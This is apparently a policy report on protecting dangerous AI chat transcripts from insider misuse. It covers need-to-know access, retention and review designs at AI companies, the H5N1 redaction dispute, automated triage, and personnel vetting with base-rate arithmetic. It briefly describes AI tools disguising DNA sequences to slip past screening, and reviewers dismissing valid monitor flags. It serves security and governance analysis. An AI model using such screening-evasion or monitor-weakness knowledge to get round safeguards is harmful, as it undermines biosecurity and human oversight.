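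A reviewer assigned a conversation about a toxin needs to know what the conversation says. If the software also lets that reviewer search every other flagged conversation, the company has violated least privilege, even if the reviewer never uses the search. By contrast, an engineer who maintains the storage system needs permission to move and back up the files but doesn't need to know their contents. Encryption can let the engineer do this work without being able to read the files.

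Need-to-know access limits the damage from an insider more than it lowers the chance of having one. Suppose 20 reviewers handle 1,000 dangerous transcripts a year. If everyone can open everything, one dishonest reviewer can take all 1,000, and a leak leaves 20 suspects. If each reviewer can open only the 50 transcripts assigned to them, a dishonest one can take 5% of the total, and the assignment record shows which reviewer had access to a leaked transcript.

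However, 50 transcripts may be enough to cover a whole subject. If all 1,000 concerned the same ten-step project, and each covered one step at random, a reviewer with 50 of them would have about a 95% chance of seeing every step. With ten, the chance would be below 0.1%. A company that wants this protection therefore has to limit both how many cases each reviewer opens and how many of those cases concern the same subject.

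People also find the rule hard to follow. The Marine Corps guidance attributes this to the natural desire to be friendly and helpful. In review work, the likely lapse is that a reviewer asks a colleague whether an answer looks dangerous. If software chooses the second reader and opens the case for them, the colleague doesn't have to refuse a request for help.

### A controlled review from flag to deletion

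OpenAI allows authorized staff and service providers to open ChatGPT users' content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to support users or fix problems, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It limits access to people with a need to know, trains them first, and monitors and logs every access. How strictly a need-to-know rule limits access depends on how narrowly the company defines the task, and the last of these reasons is very broad because almost any conversation could help improve a model.

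Anthropic's rules for its most capable models, which it calls covered models, took effect on June 9, 2026. By November, they applied to six models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Under the rules, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for organizations that previously had an agreement that it would store nothing. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains who may read this material.

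By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A person can get access only through a controlled path, such as when an automated system flags something. This stops reviewers from browsing, although Anthropic gives flagging only as an example, so its wording allows other grounds for access. The flagging system also needs protection, because anyone who could create false flags could choose which conversations to open.

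Only a small set of approved reviewers can use the path. Anthropic does not disclose how many there are or how it approves them. As part of a wider security effort in 2026, Anthropic also cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data. Standing access stays on whether or not anyone has a case to work on, so removing it reduces what a thief could do with a stolen password, though it does less against a dishonest approved reviewer.

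The next step is to keep the reviewer from taking a copy. Anthropic's published rules offer little assurance that it does this. The July 2026 version referred readers to a technical white paper on the threats to retained data and the controls against them, but that reference was gone by October. Neither version promises that the reviewers' software prevents them from copying or exporting a conversation. Anthropic may block export without saying so, but customers could not hold the company to doing so. Even a perfect block on export would not have stopped the TaskUs employee who photographed her screen.

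Anthropic records every access in a log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify. The log can deter a reviewer who fears getting caught, and after a leak investigators can use it to see who opened the case. If somebody reads it regularly, it can also expose odd behavior, such as someone opening cases at unusual hours. But a dishonest reviewer who opens an assigned case leaves the same entry as an honest one. Eligible customers can get their own record of when Anthropic staff opened their data, so people who do not work with the reviewer can also check for misuse.

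Finally, a reviewer's permission to see the material should expire. Anthropic deletes retained data after 30 days, except for flagged material and data the law requires it to keep. Its general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years. Investigators may need that long, but it means the most hazardous conversations are stored longest. Neither company discloses how soon a reviewer loses access to a closed case. Reviewers can also remember what they read after the data is deleted, so limiting that risk requires having fewer people read it.

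### The plan to share the H5N1 papers selectively

The best-known attempt to share hazardous biology research only with those who needed it failed before it took effect. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to model flu transmission in people. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

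The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel with no power to block publication, to review both papers. The board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish them without the details that could enable misuse. A statement reproduced in a National Academies timeline said the government was working on a way to give people with a legitimate need secure access to the missing details, since flu researchers and health officials could use them. The journals agreed in principle, provided the government built such a system, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

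The government never did. In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought experts to Geneva to discuss the papers. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reports that they considered the public health need urgent and thought the complexity of national and international laws would make it difficult to create and regulate a sharing system quickly. They judged redaction "not viable" for these two papers but accepted that the world might need a sharing system later.

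Redaction was self-defeating under export law, which can restrict information as well as equipment. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while researchers share their results openly, as Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, explained in an NPR story carried by WUTC (2012). The authors lost the exemption when they agreed to remove details, and US and Dutch controls took effect. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, a later article on horsepox, points out that the US controls would have kept the information from public health partners abroad, who were among the people the planners most wanted to reach.

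At the end of March, the NSABB reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). Fouchier then had to wait because the Dutch government, unlike the American one, had not lifted the export restrictions that resulted from the plan to redact, as CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* reported in April.

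Board members gave different explanations for the reversal. In its formal findings, the majority said that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data could help track dangerous strains in the wild, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters believed Fouchier's paper was still directly usable and that its benefits would be slow to arrive. But Michael Imperiale said a major factor was that limited sharing could not be arranged. Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board found it "couldn't make redaction work", partly because no agency was willing to distribute the details to those who needed them.

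The case is weak evidence that selective sharing can't work, because the board had also changed its mind about the danger. It is better evidence that someone has to set up the legal basis and find a willing organization before the sensitive material arrives. Both the majority and the dissenters saw a "critical need" for a controlled way to share such information. Several years later, the National Academies wrote in a project description that it was still unclear whether practical mechanisms existed.

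An AI company can restrict access more easily among its own staff, since it decides which employees can open a case. The H5N1 problems could recur when it needs a specialist in another country or wants to warn a foreign competitor. An answer in a private review queue is not openly published research, so the company might need a license even to discuss the answer if its subject falls under export controls.

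### Tiered release of Microsoft's DNA-screening data

Companies that make DNA to order screen the requested sequences for dangerous ones. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues tested whether biological AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences well enough to pass this screening. They concluded that some of the study's data and tools could help someone probe or bypass it. Microsoft therefore arranged tiered access to this material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), so that applicants have to meet stricter conditions to get the riskier parts. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes the arrangement.

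Microsoft had a partner organization to manage access, which the H5N1 planners lacked. It was also sharing data and tools from a finished study, and governments were not disputing who should get them. The arrangement is a useful precedent for publishing a result while withholding the parts that would help an attacker. Whether it keeps those parts from the wrong people will depend on how well anyone can vet applicants and on what approved users do with their copies.

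Carter and Butchello propose a similar system for biological AI tools in general, with four risk levels. Developers would fully release only the lowest-risk tools, and users would have to show that they are legitimate to get the rest. Carter and Butchello would accept less demanding checks on people who only send questions to a model on the developer's computers, because the developer stays in control and can monitor use. Someone who downloads a whole model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can never take it back.

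The same reasoning favors letting reviewers view transcripts in the company's own software instead of sending them files. The comparison is imperfect because reading a method is enough to obtain it, while a user can query a hosted model repeatedly without obtaining the model.

### Removing parts of a case

How much a company can hide from a reviewer depends on what the reviewer must decide. A reviewer judging whether a user means harm needs the user's messages and often some information about who the user is, but may not need the instructions the model gave. A specialist judging whether those instructions would work doesn't need the user's name.

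| What the reader sees | What the reader can decide | What the reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trends across many users | Which kinds of misuse are growing | Any particular user |
| Category and severity of an alert | Whether an account needs attention | Why the alarm went off |
| Summary of one case | Whether to open the full case | Whatever the summary left out |
| Transcript without technical details | What the user probably intended | Whether the answer would work |
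| Full transcript | Intent and accuracy | Evidence in other conversations |

The most direct method is to redact the sensitive details, but a person or program has to read the full version first. Using a person only moves the exposure to a different employee, and software will miss some details. A program that catches 95% of sensitive details would still miss at least one in about 40% of transcripts that contained ten. A single missed detail is usually harmless unless it is the hardest part of the project.

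Hiding the model's answers is not always enough either. In the bird flu conversations that Anthropic investigated, the most sensitive material was what the researcher had typed. Experts also have to agree on what to remove, and the NSABB's 12-to-6 split suggests they often won't.

A summary can leave out the core technical details. Anthropic's Clio system summarizes at the most general level, showing staff only broad patterns of use. Each pattern must come from a minimum number of conversations, and staff cannot access the originals. Clio could help a company notice that questions about a subject were becoming more common, but a trend would not be fair grounds for banning a user.

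Summaries of single cases are more useful for enforcement, but an error in a summary affects everyone who reads it. Suppose a reviewer with the full transcript of a real weapons case fails to recognize it one time in ten. Two reviewers working independently would both miss it 1% of the time. If they instead read the same summary, and summaries omit the decisive clue in 5% of cases, they would both miss about 6%. Adding a third reader would reduce this only to about 5.1%, because no reader can find a clue the summary left out. The company would do better to have someone read a random sample of the dismissed cases in full, which would also show how often the summaries omit something important.

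Splitting a case between reviewers limits what each one learns. Suppose two reviewers each see half of a dangerous method, neither half is useful alone, and each reviewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking their half in a year. If they act independently, the chance that both leak is 1 in 100 million. The chance that at least one leaks is about 2 in 10,000, double that of a single reviewer, but one half alone is useless. The benefit shrinks if one half contains the hardest step, or if an outsider recruits both reviewers.

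A more basic drawback of splitting is that some misuse is visible only when someone looks at everything together. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention for this reason. One of its examples is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A reviewer given three of those prompts might take the sender for a clumsy user. Splitting therefore works much better for a long technical answer, which specialists can check step by step, than for a suspicious account history like the Moscow procurement manager's.

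### Letting software read first

Software can check a whole account without showing it to a person, so companies increasingly use AI to decide what people need to see. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download and run. The models label content according to a written policy they are given and output their reasoning. A reviewer could check that reasoning without opening the conversation, although it may well repeat parts of a dangerous answer.

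Automated triage can greatly reduce how much people have to read. In Anthropic's search through 133 million exchanges from its feedback platforms, staff read only 92 transcripts. People then depend on the software to assess everything they don't open.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since designed systems in which their staff need not read flagged conversations from certain business customers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert but none of the content. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate.

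OpenAI made an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. It keeps them for manual review because US law requires it to report such material. Reviewers will therefore still see one of the most distressing kinds of content, even from customers whose biology conversations nobody at OpenAI can open.

Anthropic followed in September with a similar design, which it developed with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that human review of flags still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. But many customers, especially in regulated industries, wanted their own employees to do the review, because strict rules govern who may see their legal files or drug-safety reports. Under the new system, flags go straight to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in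 your cloud* tells security chiefs that they are now responsible for staffing the alert queue.

These systems reduce the number of AI company employees who can read hazardous content, but they shift some of the reading to customers' security teams, whom the AI company has not vetted. A bank's security team is well placed to recognize a stolen password, since it knows who works there and what they normally do. But the team is unlikely to have the expertise to judge a conversation about virology, and might forward the conversation to several colleagues to find out what it means.

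The design also assumes that the customer wants to stop the misuse. If a company's managers were behind a weapons project, the detailed alert would go to the people running it. The covert platform in the chikungunya case would have had good reason to ignore such an alert. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing its customers carefully. While the new system is rolling out, Anthropic lets eligible organizations use some covered models without any retention, but its real-time classifiers still check their traffic, and it can withdraw the arrangement if someone abuses it.

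Automated review does not eliminate insider risk at the AI company either. To scan a conversation, software has to read it in unencrypted form, wherever the customer stores it. The engineers who write and update that software could expose conversations, so their permissions need as much attention as the reviewers' did.

### A nuclear classifier without the secrets

The problem is harder for nuclear weapons, because the people who know which questions are dangerous may be forbidden to explain why. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. NNSA experts wrote a list of signs that separate weapons work from ordinary conversations about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They restricted access to the list but kept classified information out of it so that Anthropic's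 engineers could use it to build the classifier.

In preliminary tests on artificial conversations, the classifier caught about 95% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was about 96%. The engineers learned what to look for without learning the underlying secrets. A similar list could help biology reviewers recognize cases they should pass along unread, but the list would itself need protection, as any detailed guideline would.

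The absence of false alarms in a test does not show that they would be rare in use. If a test included 100 harmless conversations and the classifier passed them all, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 30,000 false alarms. People or other software would then have to sort them, using more context than the classifier had.

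### When context decides the case

Context often distinguishes research from misuse. In the chikungunya case, an accurate summary of the virus and experiments that left out the military institute would have made the request look routine. The person or model writing a summary can't always identify which details will matter, because a detail's importance may depend on something in another account.

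A sensible compromise is to reveal a case in stages. The reviewer starts with the alert and a summary, asks for the redacted transcript if those don't settle the case, and opens the full text only after recording a reason. Each request is a new need-to-know decision about a specific piece of information. Reviewers would close most harmless cases early, and specialists would see the full technical content only when its accuracy mattered. The extra steps take time, so a small group of approved reviewers would decide fewer cases.

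Reviewers may also stop too soon. In a different kind of review, Anthropic staff checked training environments (the simulated tasks in which its models learn) that automated monitors had flagged. Anthropic found that staff sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use longer than they should have been. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A reviewer who has seen many false alarms and has only a summary could easily make the same mistake, so it would make sense to require reviewers to read the full text before dismissing a severe alert.

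Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff can't read the relevant conversations unless the customer chooses to share them to appeal or explain. A refusal may look suspicious, because an innocent biologist has a good reason to share them and someone planning an attack does not. But a hospital might also refuse to protect patients' records, and a drug company might refuse to protect its trade secrets. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to cut off the customer while knowing little more than the alert's category and severity.

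## Background checks, reliability programs and security clearances

Even a company that shows its reviewers very little of each case has to decide whom to trust, and many of Anthropic's vendors were badly equipped to do so. A developer can do some kinds of better vetting on its own, but governments control the other kinds and mostly don't offer them to AI companies.

"Vetting" can mean four things. A commercial background check confirms a person's identity and looks for a criminal record. List screening compares the person with government records of terrorists, fugitives and others barred by law. A reliability program monitors the person for signs of trouble after they start work. A security clearance, which is needed to see classified information, usually requires a broader government investigation of the person's life.

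| Kind of vetting | What it examines | Who decides | How long it lasts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial background check | Identity, right to work, job history, convictions | Employer | Usually one check at hiring | Clean records and later changes |
| List screening | Criminal, immigration and terrorism records | Government | Up to three years for work with dangerous pathogens | People no agency knows about |
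| Reliability program | Character, behavior, colleagues' reports | Employer | As long as the person has access | Problems nobody sees or reports |
| Security clearance | Much of a person's life, including finances | Government | As long as the job requires it, subject to review | Skilled liars and later changes |

### What an employer can check alone

Britain's Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which everyone with access to government assets must pass, is a typical basic check. According to *National security vetting*, the government's guide to its clearance levels, the employer confirms the person's identity, right to work and job history. The employer also checks for unspent convictions, which a person must still disclose under British law.

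A background check can stop people who lie about their identity or have already been caught doing something serious, but it can't stop a first offender. A reviewer who takes a bribe after a year in the job may have had a clean record when hired, and a hostile state would choose an infiltrator with no record of wrongdoing.

Job advertisements give some idea of what developers ask for. OpenAI's 2026 advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* requires at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and "excellent judgment" in handling sensitive biological information. The specialist would help write test questions, review what outside researchers extract from the models, and invite experts to join the testing. The advertisement mentions a background check, within the limits of laws that protect applicants with criminal records.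 It does not mention a security clearance or continuing checks, and the job can be remote.

OpenAI's advertisement requires eight years of experience in a small field, which also makes applicants easier to vet because an employer can call their past supervisors and colleagues. But the requirement selects people who could use the hazardous content they read. One advertisement is weak evidence of a company's practice, since OpenAI may run checks that the advertisement doesn't mention.

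Anthropic also vets organizations that want exemptions from its biological filters. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes checking that the organization is legitimate, has basic security measures and has followed the usage policy. A university could pass these checks without anyone vetting the researcher who will use the exemption.

### Screening against government lists

The US government requires an FBI security risk assessment before anyone may have access to select agents, the pathogens and toxins that it considers a severe threat to health or agriculture. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) explains that analysts search criminal, immigration and terrorism records, some of them classified. They also search Canadian police data and mental health records held by the military and the Department of Veterans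 Affairs.

The analysts look for specific legal bars listed in the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. These bars include a conviction or pending indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, a dishonorable discharge, commitment to a mental institution, and membership in a terrorist organization. The law also bars citizens of countries the United States regards as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. Psychiatric treatment alone is not on the list, so Bruce Ivins's long history of mental illness would not have excluded him.

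The FBI reports whether a bar applies, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture then decides whether to approve the person. They must refuse anyone who is barred, and may refuse anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts at most three years. The FBI monitors approved people and is automatically notified if one of them is arrested. Anyone refused has 180 days to appeal, but the refusal stands while the appeal is pending.

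By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about one for every 177 assessments. This rate reflects how often the legal bars apply and is a poor measure of how many applicants were dangerous. For example, someone who has used marijuana in the past year fails, even in a state where it is legal.

An AI company can't use this system for its reviewers, because only an organization registered to hold select agents can request an assessment, and the rules cover the agents, not text about them. A specialist recruited from a registered laboratory may already have passed. Applicants must be physically in the United States, so a moderator in Manila could not apply.

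Under the Federal Select Agent Program, people have access to an agent if they could get hold of it, whether or not they ever do. By that standard, a reviewer has access to every case the software would let them open. The program also lets unapproved people, such as cleaners, enter a laboratory if an approved escort stays with them and can stop them from taking anything. An escort would be much less useful in a review room, since nobody can stop a person from remembering what is on the screen.

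The closest precedent for screening large numbers of private employees comes from the chemical industry. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards applied to US sites with dangerous quantities of certain chemicals, and by 2023 they covered about 3,200 sites. CISA's *CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standard (RBPS) 12* required checks of identity, criminal history, right to work and terrorist ties for people with access to restricted areas. Companies could do the first three checks themselves but needed the government for the last because private firms have no access to the terrorist watchlist.

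CISA ran that screening from 2015 until July 2023, when Congress let the whole program expire. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that the government vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. The screening cost CISA around $500,000 a year, which works out at roughly $8 per person over its lifetime, not counting the companies' own costs. Being on the watchlist means that the government has linked someone to terrorism, which does not prove that any of the 13 planned to misuse chemicals.

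In *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, Murray (2023), writing as CISA's head of chemical security, estimated that companies had made decisions about some 36,000 people without this screening during four months of the lapse, and that CISA would probably have identified a known or suspected terrorist among them. At the later figure of 13 in 500,000, the expected number is 0.94 and the chance of at least one is about 60%, which narrowly supports her claim.

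GAO recommended that CISA find a way for chemical companies to have their staff screened voluntarily. CISA officials had told GAO that the lack of screening posed significant risks, but the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, rejected the recommendation, citing legal and privacy problems, limited resources, and the need to give people a way to challenge mistakes. Because the department refused this service for chemical companies, AI companies have little prospect of getting it for reviewers, who only read about chemicals, at least without a new law.

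### Reliability programs

Laboratories that handle Tier 1 select agents, those with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, must also run a reliability program. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* recommends judging the "whole person" by weighing favorable information against unfavorable. A laboratory can verify degrees and consider arrests and minor offenses that would not affect the FBI's result. It can ask referees whether the applicant has conflicting loyalties or might be vulnerable to coercion. An applicant who admits an old offense is judged more favorably than one who tries to hide it. For supervisors, the laboratory may also look at complaints and at what departing staff said about them.

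The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to keep monitoring people after they gain access. Laboratories must also have procedures for people to report their own problems or those of colleagues, and must train them in how to do so. Each laboratory chooses its monitoring methods, which might include annual performance reviews, health evaluations or repeated criminal record checks.

This kind of vetting probably suits AI companies best. They can start it without the government's permission, and it can detect debts, grudges and outside pressure that develop after hiring. Ivins's colleagues watched him deteriorate without reporting it, a failure that peer reporting is meant to prevent.

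However, peer reporting depends on colleagues seeing each other work. TaskUs caught the employee who photographed customers' data partly because people saw her do it. Contractors who label data at home have no colleagues around them, and their supervisor may know little about them beyond their quality scores. A reliability program would therefore work much better for a small team in an office than for thousands of people on a human feedback platform.

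A reliability program can make people hide their problems. A reviewer who expects to lose the job after admitting to depression or debt will keep quiet. This secrecy is a particular problem in review work because the company wants distressed reviewers to ask for counseling. Moving people temporarily to other work at the same pay would give them less reason to hide trouble. Colleagues may also report someone for being unpopular or foreign.

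### Why a developer can't simply clear its reviewers

Governments already use security clearances to decide who may read dangerous information, so clearances seem an obvious way to screen reviewers. US guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (1998) call for examining "a sufficient period of a person's life" before deciding that the person may have access. Screening people against a list is less demanding, because anyone passes unless the government finds a reason to exclude them.

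In the United States, both the company and the person need approval to access classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and the company must need the information for a legitimate US or foreign government purpose. It must also be organized and located in the United States, have cleared security officials, and be sufficiently free of foreign ownership or influence.

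Individuals can't apply for their own clearances, and only the government can grant them, according to the *FAQs* of DCSA, the defense agency that handles most clearance investigations. DCSA also confirms that each company needs classified information to work on a classified contract, as its *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External* explains. Eligibility is a bigger obstacle than speed, since the *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a government progress report, gives average investigation times of 44 days for Secret cases and 57 for Top Secret ones.

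Reviewing flagged content does not normally meet these conditions. The reviewer applies a private company's rules to text that a commercial model wrote, mostly from public sources, and that no agency has classified. Content about nuclear weapons is the most likely exception, although Anthropic's engineers built their nuclear classifier without classified information.

A developer with classified contracts will already have some cleared employees and could assign them to the review queue. But it would struggle to justify clearing another 20 people to read customers' conversations. According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a clearance generally lasts only while the person works for a cleared contractor and can be expected to need classified information. The agency also says companies should reduce the number of clearances where they can. Hiring people who used to hold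 a clearance is easier, but a former clearance shows only that they passed the vetting at the time.

Britain has several levels of clearance, of which three are the most relevant here:

| British clearance | Access it allows | Main checks beyond the basic standard | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Terrorist Check | Material of value to terrorists, or people and sites at risk of attack | Questionnaire, spent convictions, Security Service records | After 10 years, or 5 for some contractors |
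| Security Check | Regular access to Secret material | The same, plus credit history | After 10 years, or 7 for some contractors |
| Developed Vetting | Regular access to Top Secret material | The same, plus full finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | After 7 years |

The Counter Terrorist Check comes closest to what an AI company needs, because a post can qualify if it gives access to information "assessed to be of value to terrorists". The British guide does not say that the information must be classified. But the government department responsible for a post decides whether it requires clearance, and no department is responsible for a moderator's job at a private AI company. A department would have to take on that responsibility, perhaps through a contract with the developer.

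*United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the government's advice to applicants, states that being cleared "does not provide a guarantee of future reliability". Peter Williams, for example, had worked for an intelligence agency, which had presumably vetted him.

People can change after they pass a background check, so the United States rechecks those with security clearances. According to an older article from Joint Base San Antonio, the government used to reinvestigate people with Secret clearances every ten years and those with Top Secret clearances every five. The *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* reports that DCSA ended these reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now enrolls people in continuous vetting, which checks records automatically. *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026) reports that cleared contractors also have to update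 their questionnaires every five years. Automatic checks quickly detect an arrest or a bankruptcy, but they miss a secret payment from a foreign buyer because it leaves no record.

### Limits from employment and export law

A British Developed Vetting interview usually lasts about three hours and covers the applicant's loyalty, family, finances, drug use, general political views, foreign travel and hobbies. A private employer that asked the same questions could easily break the law. The Federal Select Agent Program states that even the select agent rules do not override employment or privacy laws, so laboratories have to design reliability programs that comply with those laws.

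In the United States, an employer that buys a background report needs the applicant's written permission and must give them a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. Disability law also restricts medical questions. California employers generally can't ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer, and then have to consider whether the offense is relevant to the job. In the European Union, a private employer generally needs specific legal authority to process criminal records. These laws protect people from losing work over an old mistake or an illness, but they also prevent a global vendor from running the same check in every country.

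Congress wrote the FBI's bar on citizens of certain countries into law, but an AI company that adopted the same bar on its own initiative would risk a discrimination claim, because US law generally forbids employers to reject people for their national origin. A rule that only US citizens may review biology carries the same risk unless a law or government contract requires it. Security clearances do require citizenship. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* describes clearance applicants as US citizens, while immigrants can receive only a more limited authorization.

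Export law can require a company to consider nationality. Under US rules, letting a foreign national read controlled technical information counts as an export to that person's home country, even if both people are in the United States. This is called a "deemed export". The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees. It also exempts published information, which includes much of what a model writes about weapons. The company may need a license for the rest, depending on the subject and the reader's country.

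The unpublished material is also what a company would most want an expert to read. It includes users' laboratory data and perhaps new methods that a model has produced. A company can't tell whether a conversation contains controlled information until a person or a program has read it, and by then an export to a foreign reviewer may already have occurred. Software could sort the queue first and send anything that looks controlled to reviewers who don't need a license. It would miss some cases, and giving the most interesting work to citizens and permanent residents might lead to complaints.

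A company that sends controlled information to a moderator in the Philippines is making an ordinary export, whatever the moderator's nationality, so outsourcing doesn't avoid export rules. These rules also don't screen for trustworthiness. For example, export law would have let Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, read information that it keeps from a foreign colleague.

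### Ten malicious applicants in 100,000

Even a lawful and quite accurate check will flag more honest people than malicious ones, because so few applicants are malicious. Suppose 100,000 people apply for review jobs and 10 of them plan to misuse their access. A check that catches 70% of malicious applicants and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones would flag 7 malicious applicants and about 2,000 honest ones.

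The check catches 7 of the 10. It also flags 2% of the 99,990 honest applicants, or about 2,000 people. The company ends up with a list of about 2,007 names, 7 of them malicious, while 3 malicious applicants pass. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is:

7 ÷ (7 + 2,000) ≈ 0.35%, or about 1 in 287

A flag therefore raises the chance that someone is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 287, but the person is still almost certainly honest. Among those who pass, the chance falls to about 1 in 33,000.

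The company could reject all 2,007, which would remove most of the malicious applicants and only 2% of applicants overall. But about 2,000 of the people rejected would be honest, and some of them would fail the same check at every other AI company. Rejecting them also harms the company more when qualified applicants are scarce, as they are among specialists in biological weapons.

Alternatively, the company could run a second check on everyone flagged and reject only those who fail both. If this check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it would flag about 45 people, around 5 of them malicious. The company would then reject far fewer innocent applicants, but it would catch only about half of the malicious ones. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an infiltrator with a carefully prepared clean record could pass every check that relies on records.

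The result depends heavily on how common malicious applicants are. The table applies the original check to 100,000 applicants at three different rates.

| Malicious applicants | Caught | Missed | Honest people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | About 2,000 | 0.35% |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | About 2,000 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 1,980 | 26% |

The most sensitive jobs attract infiltrators, so a flag on an applicant for the specialist team may deserve more weight than the same flag on a general moderator. The specialist team is also small enough for someone to investigate each flag. Both are reasons to spend most of the vetting budget on the few most sensitive roles.

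Screening against the terrorist watchlist produces different errors. Matches are fairly specific, so it flags far fewer than 2% of people, though it can confuse people with similar names. But it can find only people the government already suspects. The 13 matches among 500,000 chemical workers were known suspects, and the number of unsuspected people who posed a threat could have been higher or lower.

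Vetting can also reduce risk by discouraging malicious people from applying. Suppose that half of the 10 malicious applicants stay away because they expect questions about their past. The check then catches 3.5 of the remaining 5 on average and misses 1.5, half as many as before. Its record would look worse, because it would catch fewer malicious people while raising the same 2,000 false alarms, but the company would be safer.

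Verifying identity probably provides much of this deterrent. A person who applies under their real name knows that investigators could find them after a leak, and a person who wants to use a false name has to create an identity that will pass the check. Continued checks may also make someone who was honest when hired less tempted to leak later. Deterrence is weakest against a state that can supply a candidate who is loyal to it and has a real degree and a clean record.

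### What AI rules ask for

The insider-risk measures in rules written for AI companies mostly protect model weights. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) is voluntary, and companies sign it to help show that they comply with EU law. It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have or could obtain access to the weights of unreleased models, or to the systems that control this access. These checks don't cover a reviewer who only reads transcripts, however dangerous the transcripts are. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company.

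Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 security measures, introduced in May 2025, were also meant to stop attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic excluded both "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders" from the standard's scope. The policy's published history shows that Anthropic had widened this exclusion the same month, and that the previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

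Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who had access to systems that process model weights or could request it temporarily. A basic insider was anyone without such access, which would include most reviewers. The standard therefore covered a dishonest reviewer acting alone, but only as someone who might steal the weights. It did not cover a reviewer working for a foreign government.

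This does not show that Anthropic left transcripts unprotected, since its wider security program also covers customer data. In October 2024, Anthropic had also outlined a broader, nonbinding plan for internal employee clearance levels, permissions for each role, and an insider threat program that would encourage staff to report risks. The clearances would not involve a government investigation. The plan's examples of sensitive information were about how Anthropic trains its models, not about weapons.

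Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Its August risk report took the vendors' poor screening into account, so in practice Anthropic now treats vetting people who can obtain hazardous answers as part of its catastrophic risk assessment. The 2025 security standard did not treat vetting this way.

Companies have good reason to guard model weights most closely, since a thief could question a stolen model indefinitely. But some protections for weights don't protect the text a model produces. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that store its weights, which works because the files are so large. A dangerous answer may be no longer than an email, so such a limit would not stop it.

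Anyone at Anthropic who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The same controls would work well for reviewers who need to open the full text of a severe biology case. A dishonest reviewer who had passed the background check at hiring would then still need an accomplice or a believable reason for each case.

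## How security requirements delay added review capacity

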